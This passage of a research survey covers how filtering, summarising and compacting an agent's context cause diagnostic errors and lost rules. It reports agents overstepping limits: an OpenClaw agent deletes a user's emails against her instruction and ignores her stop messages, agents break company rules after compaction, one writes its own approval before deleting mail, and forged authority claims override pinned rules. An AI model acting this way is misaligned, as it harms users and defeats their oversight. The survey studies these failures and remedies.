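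An undisclosed filter can therefore be worse than having no log, since an agent without one would have kept its estimate at 0.30 and checked. With other priors, the filter also makes the agent's first guess worse. If configuration changes caused 60% of such incidents, an agent without a log would blame the change and be right 60% of the time. An agent that assumed the filtered log was complete would put the probability that a change was the cause at 0.07, blame the database, and be right 40% of the time.

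This does not contradict Good's theorem or the data-processing inequality, because the harm comes from the agent's false belief that the log is complete. The agent can correct for the missing lines only if it suspects a gap, but a moderate suspicion is enough here. If it thought it equally likely that the log was complete and that a filter had removed the INFO lines, it would put the probability of a configuration change at 0.19, which is high enough to justify the five-minute check.

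### Root-cause analysis by agents

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether language models can find the cause of a failure. It contains 335 failures from three business systems and more than 68 GB of telemetry, made up of logs, metrics (regular measurements such as memory use) and request traces. A request trace records the path of one request through the services that handle it, and is different from the trace of an agent's run. Engineers removed every failure whose cause they could not find in the telemetry, so the full data contained the cause of each remaining failure.

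That much data does not fit in a context window, so Xu and colleagues compared three ways of selecting from it. The first was a random sample of 53 of the 1,263 kinds of metric, at one value per minute, plus similarly thinned logs and request traces. With this sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 13 of the 335 failures (3.9%). The second replaced the random metrics with ones that engineers had identified as helpful, and the model diagnosed 18 (5.4%). The third let the model write code to query the raw telemetry, and it diagnosed 38 (11.3%). Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with code (2.7%) than with the random sample (6.3%), because it rarely recovered from errors in its own code.

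Choosing the right metrics therefore helped these models very little. Later work suggests that they lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw. Gopal and Krishnan ran GPT-5.2 on OpenRCA and gave every version of their agent the same evidence, which a script had extracted once. They then added rules, drawn from failures in one installation of a system, about which patterns of measurements indicate which faults. On a second installation, the share of fully correct diagnoses rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. Because the evidence was the same, the gain cannot have come from restoring omitted material. They also report that RCAFlow, the strongest earlier system, scored 34% to 47% with its knowledge base and 10% to 16% without it across OpenRCA's three systems. According to *DataTrace* (2026), strong models still solve well under half of the cases.

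Some of the remaining failures may be omission errors. To look for them, Gopal and Krishnan gave a second agent the correct answer and asked it to build a chain of evidence leading to it. If it succeeded, they classed the original failure as a gap in reasoning. If no available source held the needed signal, they classed it as ambiguity in the data. The count of ambiguous cases is a lower bound, because an agent that knows the answer can often assemble a chain that the evidence alone would not have suggested. A reasonable rule in their extraction script can also hide a cause. The script excludes any metric that stays constant all day, so if someone set a limit too low the day before and left it there, the script would omit the metric that records it.

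When evidence is selected in stages, an early mistake can remove evidence from every later stage. An early version of the system in *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026) picked out components with abnormal metrics and showed the model only the logs and request traces of those components. A later version started from request traces instead, and accuracy rose to 41.75%. Combining all the sources brought it to 48.25%. Several things changed between versions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the early selection. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model sees only "evidence cards" that a fixed program prepares from the raw telemetry, so it can't recover a cause that the program failed to extract.

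Riddell and colleagues gave six open models lists of alerts extracted from logs, metrics and request traces, and withheld one type at a time. Without metrics, accuracy at naming the faulty component typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy at naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points. Withholding request traces often improved the results, apparently because their alerts were numerous and noisy. So withholding alerts caused omission errors or prevented distraction errors, depending on the type withheld. The largest improvement from withholding traces, up to 28 points, was in the validity of the propagation paths the models proposed. But a path counted as valid if it existed on a map of the system, even if the fault had not spread along it.

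An agent can also name the right component without finding the causal context. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 500 failures. Researchers had caused the failures on purpose, so they could work forward from the known fault and label each step of its spread. On average, the models found at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They named the exact set of root causes in 20.7%. Roughly a fifth of the diagnoses that included a correct service therefore lacked a correct explanation. An engineer who acts on such a diagnosis may restart the right service without fixing whatever made it fail.

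Agents also miss evidence because of the queries they choose. Lu and colleagues analysed 5,000 runs in which agents investigated failures and could query telemetry. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service at step 37 but didn't read its metrics, then went back and blamed the service that showed the symptom. In failed runs, agents commonly drifted to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. A prototype that checked whether diagnoses rested on evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points, so some of these omissions can be avoided without collecting more data.

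### Reducing build logs

Continuous integration systems build and test software automatically after each change, and their logs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Oin (2026), in *LogDx-CI*, compared 11 ways of preparing such logs on 35 real failures from GitHub. Three models each made a diagnosis from the prepared log in a single call. A fourth set-up used an agent that could also search the original log. The score combines several measures, including whether the diagnosis names the right category of failure, the relevant files and the required evidence. A confident error is a clearly wrong diagnosis that the model rated at least 70% certain. These are six of the methods:

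| What the model received | Tokens per case | Score, single call | Confident errors, single call | Score, agent with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0% | 0.688 |
| The last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 1.9% | 0.710 |
| Lines matching failure patterns, with their neighbours | 88,355 | 0.639 | 0% | 0.722 |
| Pattern matches, or a shorter extract if they exceed 120,000 tokens | 19,844 | 0.670 | 0% | 0.747 |
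| Output of the RTK tool, error-category mode | 19,850 | 0.470 | 2.9% | 0.708 |
| Output of the RTK tool, log mode | 810 | 0.249 | 13.3% | 0.689 |

Performance was worse with the full log than with only its last 200 lines, but distraction was not the only cause. Two of the three models tended to give no answer when the input exceeded about 120,000 tokens, which also helps explain why the full log produced no confident errors.

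The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of content more clearly, because the two methods kept almost the same amount of text but their scores differed by 0.20. RTK, an open-source tool for shortening output, had removed the comparisons between expected and actual results and the structured blocks of compiler errors, which show why a test or build failed. The surrounding lines often show only that it failed.

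RTK's log mode reduced each log to about 810 tokens, and 14 of the 105 diagnoses based on these reduced logs were confidently wrong. These errors resemble those of the misinformed agent in the worked incident. But every method used the same prompt template, so the experiment does not show whether a notice about the missing lines would have prevented them.

Most of the differences between methods disappeared when the agent could search the original log. All 11 methods then scored between 0.688 and 0.749. Log mode gained 0.44, but the agent needed 2.6 searches per case, compared with about one for the best single-call method. The ranking near the top is uncertain because Oin expects scores to shift by up to 0.05 with more cases, and because a language model drafted the correct answers before Oin checked them.

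Gentler filtering seems safer. *LogSieve* (2026) reports cutting 42% of lines and 40% of tokens from the build logs of 20 Android projects, with minimal loss of diagnostic fidelity. But build logs are also easier to filter safely. A build usually stops soon after something breaks, so the cause and the symptom are often close together and the last 200 lines can contain both, whereas in the shop's log they are separated by five minutes of traffic.

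### Sampling request traces

Large online services can't store every request trace. Alibaba's shopping platform produces about 20 pebibytes of traces a day, according to *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Many sampling methods therefore keep the abnormal traces and discard the rest, and three of the methods Wu and colleagues examined keep less than 1% of normal traces. But engineers often want normal traces for comparison. In industrial systems, up to 27% of engineers' queries fail because the sampler has discarded the trace they ask for.

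Wu and colleagues propose keeping part of every trace instead. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a function. Their tool, Autoscope, analyses the program's source code to find groups of spans that always occur together, stores one or more from each group and reconstructs the others. They applied four automated diagnosis methods to the output of several samplers, all set to keep the same share of the data. The last column is the average over those four methods:

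| Sampler | Spans containing the fault that it kept | Root cause ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Perch | 87.6% | 44.6% |
| Sifter | 85.6% | 46.9% |
| TraceMesh | 92.3% | 54.9% |
| Autoscope | 98.1% | 60.8% |
| Autoscope without the code analysis | Not reported | 27.4% |

Perch kept seven-eighths of the faulty spans, yet the diagnosis methods ranked the right cause first less than half the time. The last row suggests why. Without the code analysis, Autoscope still picks individual spans but can no longer restore the chain of calls that links them. Wu and colleagues give the example of a train-ticket system in which the function that creates orders for both first-class and economy seats becomes slow. If the sampler keeps only the slow span, an engineer can see that ordering was slow but not which kind of booking caused the slowdown.

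The comparison has no unsampled baseline, so it ranks the samplers but doesn't show how much accuracy each one loses. Where real durations are missing, Autoscope's reconstructed spans use estimates based on historical averages. The diagnosis methods were also statistical programs. A language model might handle a broken chain of calls better because it can guess how a ticket system works, or it might supply a plausible chain that is wrong.

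There is little direct evidence about how causal context affects language-model agents. None of these studies removes the lines that explain a failure while keeping the lines that report it, holding the length constant and varying whether the agent knows about the filter. Riddell and colleagues applied their severity filter in every condition, so they did not measure its effect. The better OpenRCA scores came from changing the whole method of investigation, and Oin's log reducers differ in length as well as content. Together, the studies show that selection affects diagnosis and that keeping the symptom does not guarantee a correct explanation. The drop from 0.30 to 0.02 applies to an ideal reasoner with a false belief, and how closely real agents follow it remains to be measured.

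### Keeping what later decisions depend on

Two methods from 2026 try to avoid the weaknesses of severity and recency by testing whether a piece of text affects what the agent does. *CoACT* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) trains a small model to shorten each new observation before it enters the context. To create training examples, a larger model writes eight shortened versions of an observation. The agent chooses a next action based on each version, and the method compares that action with eight actions sampled using the full text. A version passes if its three highest similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, average at least 0.6. The shortest passing versions become training examples. If none passes, the full text becomes the example, so the small model learns to leave such observations unchanged.

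Chen and colleagues tested CoACT with three agent models on 200 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. It reduced token use by 33% on average, while the success rate rose from 69.0% to 71.0%. That difference is only four tasks, and one model got slightly worse, so the result is better evidence that CoACT causes no large loss than that it improves performance. The test of the next action was essential. On the Qwen model, success was 57.0% without compression, 60.5% with CoACT, and 50.0% with a version trained to shorten text without that test. LLMLingua-2, an older compressor that scores the importance of individual tokens, also lowered success to 50.0%. With LLMLingua-2, the agent took 195 steps per task instead of 93, apparently to recover lost information, and used nearly three times as many tokens as it did without compression.

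CoACT tests only whether shortening an observation changes the agent's next action. Chen and colleagues reason correctly that if every action stays the same, the whole run stays the same, but their training procedure does not check whether every action does. Suppose the agent reads the line about the connection limit at step 5 and needs it at step 20. Removing the line does not affect step 6, so the shortened observation passes. When the method later tests the observation just before step 20, it compares full and shortened versions of that observation, but both follow the same earlier history, so the comparison cannot detect the loss of a line from step 5.

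FOCUS, a method that Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, developed at Microsoft, looks further ahead. It defines the usefulness of a past step s by how much the agent's predicted future would change without it:

U(s) = D( P(Y | H, g) ‖ P(Y | H without s, g) )

Here H is the history, g is the goal, Y is the agent's future course, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. If removing the step leaves the predicted future unchanged, U is zero. This definition can undervalue duplicated information. If two steps both record the change to the connection limit, removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged, so each scores zero even though removing both would change it. Dixit and colleagues address this by assuming a limit on the size of such overlaps.

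Computing U directly would take too much computation, so FOCUS estimates it. When the history exceeds a set size, a model drafts several plans for the rest of the task and lists the past steps that each planned step depends on. The score of a past step is the share of plans that depend on it. If two plans out of three rely on a password the agent found at step 4, that step scores 0.67. FOCUS keeps steps that score above a threshold word for word. A second, "defensive" stage then reviews the others and keeps any whose removal might make the agent repeat a mistake or lose track of the state of its environment.

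On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, GPT-4.1 completed 56.0% of tasks with its full history. With plan-based selection alone, it completed 56.5%, and the largest context in a run shrank by 35% on average. With the defensive stage added, it completed 64.9%, but the largest context shrank by only 16%. Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping steps that the plans had not cited, such as failed logins and rejected requests. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, the defensive stage made little difference. GPT-4.1 completed 76.8% of those tasks with its full history, 78.9% with plan-based selection alone, and 77.9% with the defensive stage added.

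The AppWorld result bears on the main objection to all such methods, that nobody knows until later what will be relevant. There would be no reason for a plan drafted at 14:05 to cite the connection limit, because the timeouts would not have started. The defensive stage helps with events that already look like failures, but a routine settings change does not look like one. Wu and colleagues likewise observe that engineers cannot predict which request traces they will want. Neither CoACT nor FOCUS was tested on diagnosing incidents, where such surprises are normal. Their benchmarks mostly set a goal at the start, which makes the agent's future needs easier to predict.

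If the agent can search the original log, no one has to predict what will be relevant, and in Oin's experiment this access compensated for even the worst log reducer. But the agent must have a reason to search. An agent that gives a configuration change a probability of 0.30 would look for one, but at 0.02 it would not, even if it could retrieve the full log with one command.

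## Rules and progress lost when history is summarised

In February 2026 an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, without her approval. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that she had asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". It kept deleting emails when she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

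The evidence for that cause is Yue's account. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, also attributes the explanation to her on its page *Summer Yue*. Neither page includes the summary, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained the instruction. Compaction also does not explain why the agent ignored her later messages, unless they never reached the model while it was working. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the instruction, so an agent that had lost it could have given the same answer.

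Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues collected 20 of the resulting summaries and continued from each five times, using neutral messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. Five of the 20 summaries had kept the instruction not to act. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 continuations from those summaries and in 28 of the other 75. These results make Yue's explanation plausible, but it remains unproven in her case.

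### Facts, rules and the agent's place in its task

A summary can lose a fact, a standing rule (one that applies until someone changes it) or the agent's place in its task. For example, an agent sorting an inbox might lose the address of the user's accountant, the instruction to wait for approval, or the knowledge that it has already sorted the first 300 messages. Some of these losses are easier for the agent to notice and repair than others.

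Summaries lose facts quickly, but an agent can often look them up again. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its memory along the way. With only its latest summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it could retrieve what the summaries had dropped, it recalled about 95%. The loss can also show in the agent's answers. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude summarised 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered 20 questions. It got eight right, and for the other twelve it reported that the information was gone.

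When a summary drops a rule, nothing alerts the agent. It can complete its task without the rule, and the omission doesn't cause any later step to fail. If the user stated the rule only in conversation, the agent also cannot look it up. Instructions about how to work seem to survive summarisation less well than general knowledge. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), a model that had been through three rounds of compaction retained 62.0% of the general knowledge from a conversation but only 36.3% of the corrections to its way of working.

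### Governance Decay

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test is a single session that begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work then fills the context, and the harness compacts it. Finally, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes all the data the agent needs, so it has no need to refuse for lack of information. A program then checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, for example an outside address among the recipients.

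Chen wrote nine tasks. Five involve rules particular to an organisation:

- no email to outside addresses
- email only in English
- status reports only through a set channel
- database changes only in one cloud region
- no purchases above $100

The other four involve general safety norms against destroying a production database, reading a private login key, disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs.

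Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule when it was visible in the full context, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. They took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes when they had never received the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a larger run with five of the models, the average increase was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

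DeepSeek-V4 broke rules more often after compaction (59%) than when it had never received the rules (37%). Chen suggests that a summary can make a forbidden request look like ordinary pending work. But each figure comes from 27 episodes, so the gap is six episodes and may be due to chance.

Whether the agents broke the rule depended on whether it survived in the summary. Another model judged whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted contexts from five of the agents. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where it had survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it had disappeared. Some of these cases come from a part of the study showing that text an agent reads during its work can also bias a summary against a rule.

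This split alone does not prove that losing the rule caused the violations, since the tasks in which rules disappear might also be the ones where agents are most likely to break them. To test the cause, Chen edited a summary directly. GLM-5.1 had never broken the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but it did so 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so these violations are omission errors.

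Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five organisational rules. The percentages are rates of violation, with 15 episodes behind each:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4 acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in about half the episodes when another model wrote the summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure, but the table shows only that the summariser made the larger difference. The agent also mattered, since DeepSeek-V4 in that role broke the rules in 55% of episodes on average, compared with 29% for Claude. A company that replaces its summariser with a cheaper model should therefore repeat its safety tests,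 even if the agent stays the same.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisational rules and by only 6 for the general safety norms. Violations of the English-only rule rose most, by 67 points, while the rates for disclosing a social security number and disabling audit logs did not rise. Models learn in training to refuse such obviously harmful requests, so they need no reminder, but they don't learn that a particular company caps purchases at $100. Developers who test compaction only with clearly dangerous requests will therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

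### Short summaries and protected messages

Chen deliberately set a tight word limit on the summaries, so ordinary ones may lose less. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline figure of 30% therefore describes severe compression. But repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four successive rounds.

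Other experiments found heavy losses without a fixed word limit. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens and used summarising prompts from Anthropic and from Pi, whose prompt OpenClaw uses. The summaries were still only a few hundred tokens long. Across all the methods tested, including simple truncation, only 17% of the rules survived. Results varied with the material. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% of rules in long research sessions but 6.7% in histories that the researchers had assembled from separate chats on similar topics. Rules were lost even though the Pi prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences.

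*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines long runs with ordinary summaries. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The agent is told not to copy the original program, use the internet or submit unoriginal work. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summarising model had been explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely: Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

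Salle and colleagues also took 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the constraints about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a summariser tends to keep what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not touch. The agent can also recover a description of the product from its files.

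A lost rule does harm only if it becomes relevant and the agent then breaks it. The probability that a rule is lost and then broken is therefore a product of three terms:

P(lost and broken) = P(lost) × P(relevant, if lost) × P(broken, if lost and relevant)

Every session in Chen's study ends with a forbidden request, so the middle term, the chance that a lost constraint becomes relevant again, is 1. For the 405 judged cases, the product is 0.78 × 1 × 0.38, or about 0.30. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries lost 19% of constraints, about half of the lost ones became relevant again, and the agent broke 29% of those, which gives a product of just under 0.03.

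In those sessions, agents broke relevant constraints somewhat more often when the summary had dropped them (7 of 24) than when it had kept them (26 of 137), but the difference may be due to chance. On ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule in 0.6% of the intervals between compactions and a kept rule in 0.3%, which may also be a chance difference. Most violations in the coding sessions, 26 of 33, were of constraints the summary had kept. The experiments show that summaries lose rules and that an agent without a rule will often break it when asked to, but not that this loss causes most violations in everyday work. Even so, a 3% risk per constraint may be too high for an agent that can delete an inbox.

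Developers can already protect permanent rules from compaction by putting them in the system message, which many harnesses preserve word for word. When Chen put rules there, compaction did not increase violations. It increased them by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's instruction, 45 when they were in the agent's memory and 33 when they were in a tool's output. But users also think of new rules while the agent is working, as Yue did, and these arrive as ordinary messages. They get the same protection only if the harness moves them into the system message.

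### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, extends that protection to rules from any source. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that is not compacted, then inserts the rules word for word after every summary. It also checks that the new context still implies them. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to 0% in all seven models. Pinning did not make the agents refuse too many permitted requests either. In a separate test with three models, agents completed 99% of such requests, which included purchases below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary full context.

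The harness has to recognise a rule before it can pin it, and Chen's method works only for rules that someone has stated explicitly. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list, which captured 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. Asking the summariser to keep every rule worked much less well. On the chat histories, where retention was lowest, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with one summariser and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. The small model probably does better because it looks for rules in one message at a time, whereas the summariser must find them in 100,000 tokens while also recording the state of the task.

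This design would miss a policy that the agent reads in a file, because the small model looks for rules only in user messages. As described, the design also never removes rules from the list, so a rule that the user has withdrawn would stay there. Deciding which rules still apply is harder than preserving their text. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) studies how rules compete with other material for space. It reports that when the rules fit, its more elaborate scheme had no measured advantage over repeating the exact rules and checking each action in advance.

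Pinning a rule also does not settle who may change it. When Chen added a recent message that falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the pinned rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. A note stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced violations only to 10%. The model receives real and false claims of authority as text in the same context and cannot reliably tell them apart, so Chen argues that real changes need a separate channel.

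### Losing track of what is done

An agent can keep its facts and rules and still lose its place in the task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps described earlier. They used OpenClaw's compaction method, with the model MiniMax-M3 as both summariser and agent. An AppWorld agent can query the apps again at any time, so if it still does worse after compaction, permanent loss of facts cannot be the whole explanation.

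They first tested whether the agent could tell it had finished. They stopped completed runs just before the final step and sampled the agent's next action ten times from each of three contexts: the full history, a summary, and a truncated history that kept the most recent turns. With the shortened versions limited to 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 77.2% with the truncated history and 44.6% with the summary. A truncated history contains less about the early work than a summary can, but it shows the last actions and their results in order. An agent that sees a payment request followed by a confirmation can tell the payment is complete. A summary may list the same progress alongside plans and old problems, which makes it harder to tell whether the task is finished.

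Min and colleagues then measured how much influence recent events keep after being summarised. They sampled 24 next actions from each of several versions of the same context and compared them with actions sampled from the full history. They used total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of actions have the same distribution and 1 when they have nothing in common. The distance was 0.149 when an older summary was followed by the recent events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered the recent events, and 0.289 when the recent events were missing. By this measure, summarising removed about 60% of the influence that the recent events had when kept word for word: (0.233 − 0.149) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.6.

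A further test ran the agent twice from the same app state, once with the recent history intact and once with the summary. Across 590 compactions, the summary led to about 11 more failed actions per hundred at the first step. It also led the agent to repeat earlier calls, especially from the second step on. The agent apparently tried to continue, ran into errors and then went back to recover what it had known. In AppWorld, a repeated query mostly wastes effort, but in real work an agent that has lost track of what it has done might pay an invoice twice.

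Min and colleagues could not fully determine whether the summaries omitted the agent's progress, distorted it or stated it in a form the agent failed to use. They also worked with budgets of a few thousand tokens, far below those of most products, so the effects may differ in size in those products. As a remedy, they rewrote the summarising prompt by comparing summaries of the same history and preferring the one that led to fewer failed or repeated actions. This recovered part of the lost success on AppWorld.

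Helping an agent keep track of its progress can conflict with preserving its rules. Hermes, another open-source agent, opens each summary with an instruction to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This should discourage the agent from repeating finished work. But the summary also has a section for the user's constraints, and an agent that took the notice literally could treat a standing rule as background too. Neither Chen nor Min and colleagues tested this combination. Pinning would avoid the conflict by keeping the rules outside the summary.

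### Prohibitions that weaken without compaction

Keeping the full history does not guarantee that an agent will follow its rules either. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models without compaction. At the second turn of a debugging session, the model read a file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three required something, such as including an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules.

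Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the required incident number. Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions declines while compliance with requirements holds, and warns that an overseer who monitors only the required items will miss the failures. One proposed explanation is that the text accumulating after a rule draws attention away from it. Another is that each correct incident number stays in the history as an example for the next answer, while leaving out bullet points creates no such example. The trials could not distinguish between these explanations.

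The detailed results support a much narrower conclusion. Only four models had data for individual rules, and in one of them, Gemma 4 31B, almost nothing decayed. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, to 53%, but the model still avoided the word "however" in every trial at turn 25 and the first person in 97%. Qwen 3.5 included the required closing tag in fewer than half of the trials at every depth. The strongest decay was therefore in the ban on bullet points, which models use habitually in long reports. Gamage did not test whether bans on disclosing passwords or running unknown code weaken similarly.

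Wang and colleagues provide broader evidence that length alone weakens rules. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could answer freely or call tools, and the researchers checked whether it followed one of six rules, such as drafting emails without sending them. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long:

| What the model received | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule near the start | 73.4% |
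| Summary of the history that had contained the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

The model disobeyed the rule about a quarter of the time when it was far back in a long history. Compaction then removed nearly all of the rule's remaining effect. The best result came from a short history with the rule close to the request, so pinning a rule can counter the effect of length as well as the loss of the rule. Gamage likewise recommends repeating prohibitions at intervals. Newer models may follow distant rules more reliably than gpt-oss-120b, which dates from 2025.

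Repeating a rule does not guarantee that the model will obey it. After compacting the inbox session, Wang and colleagues restated the instruction to wait, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case it wrote its own statement of approval and acted on it, and in another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. The tool ran without any separate check, so only the instruction in the context protected the inbox. If the tool had required the user's confirmation, losing the instruction would have led to an unwanted approval request instead of deleted emails.

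## Experiments that weigh distraction against omission

Cutting an agent's context can rescue tasks that it would have failed and break tasks that it would have solved. A success rate shows only the difference between the two. If p is the success rate with full context, r is the share of failures that the cut rescues, and b is the share of successes that it breaks, the success rate changes by

Δ = (1 − p)r − pb

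Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. After a cut to its context, it might solve eight tasks it had failed before but fail eight others that it had solved, so its success rate would stay at 60%. The gains are mostly distraction errors that the cut prevented, and the losses are mostly omission errors that it caused. But two runs of an unchanged agent also solve somewhat different tasks, and this chance variation produces about as many gains as losses. Equal numbers of gains and losses therefore do not prove that the cut had any effect.

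### Masking and summaries in software repair

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified with its full history, with masking, and with summaries. Masking hid all but the latest ten observations. The summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. "Thinking" means the model could reason at more length before acting.

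| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

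Masking at least halved the cost in four of the five set-ups, and most changes in the solve rate were within the margin of error of about four points. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, which lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Both losses are statistically significant, although Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces performance. They did not separately count the tasks that the agent solved only with a method and those it solved only without it, so the small net changes elsewhere could hide larger ones in both directions.

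Summaries also tended to prolong runs. Gemini without thinking took 52 turns on average with summaries, 50 with its full history and 44 with masking. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. If so, the omission would not lower the solve rate, because the agent would only work longer on a task it was going to fail anyway. The evidence for this is indirect, and in one set-up, Qwen3-32B without thinking, masking lengthened the runs instead, by 13%.

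The right amount of masking depends on the harness. When the researchers moved the ten-turn window to OpenHands, performance dropped sharply and matched that of summaries only after they widened the window to 58 turns. SWE-agent deletes retries after syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands can contain much less useful material. The researchers suspect this explains the difference. On 50 tasks, they also tested a hybrid that masked from the start and wrote its first summary only after several dozen turns. It cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

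### When masking helps a search agent

In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, from 4 billion to 284 billion parameters, on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that require many searches in a fixed collection of documents. They also varied the quality of the material the agent received by changing the retriever, the software that picks documents in response to a query. BM25 matches words, Qwen3-Embedding-8B matches meaning, and AgentIR-4B also uses the agent's current reasoning.

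Their masking rule has a window of five turns and never hides an observation that contains a tool error. Each placeholder records which tool the agent called and with what arguments. The harness also stores every page outside the context, so the agent can reopen a masked page without repeating the search. These are nine of the results:

| Retriever | Model | Correct, full context | Correct, masked | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
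|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| BM25 | GPT-OSS-20B | 32.7% | 38.9% | +6.2 | 35.9 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5% | 48.2% | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9% | 66.3% | +10.4 | 35.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| AgentIR | Qwen3.6-35B | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| AgentIR | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
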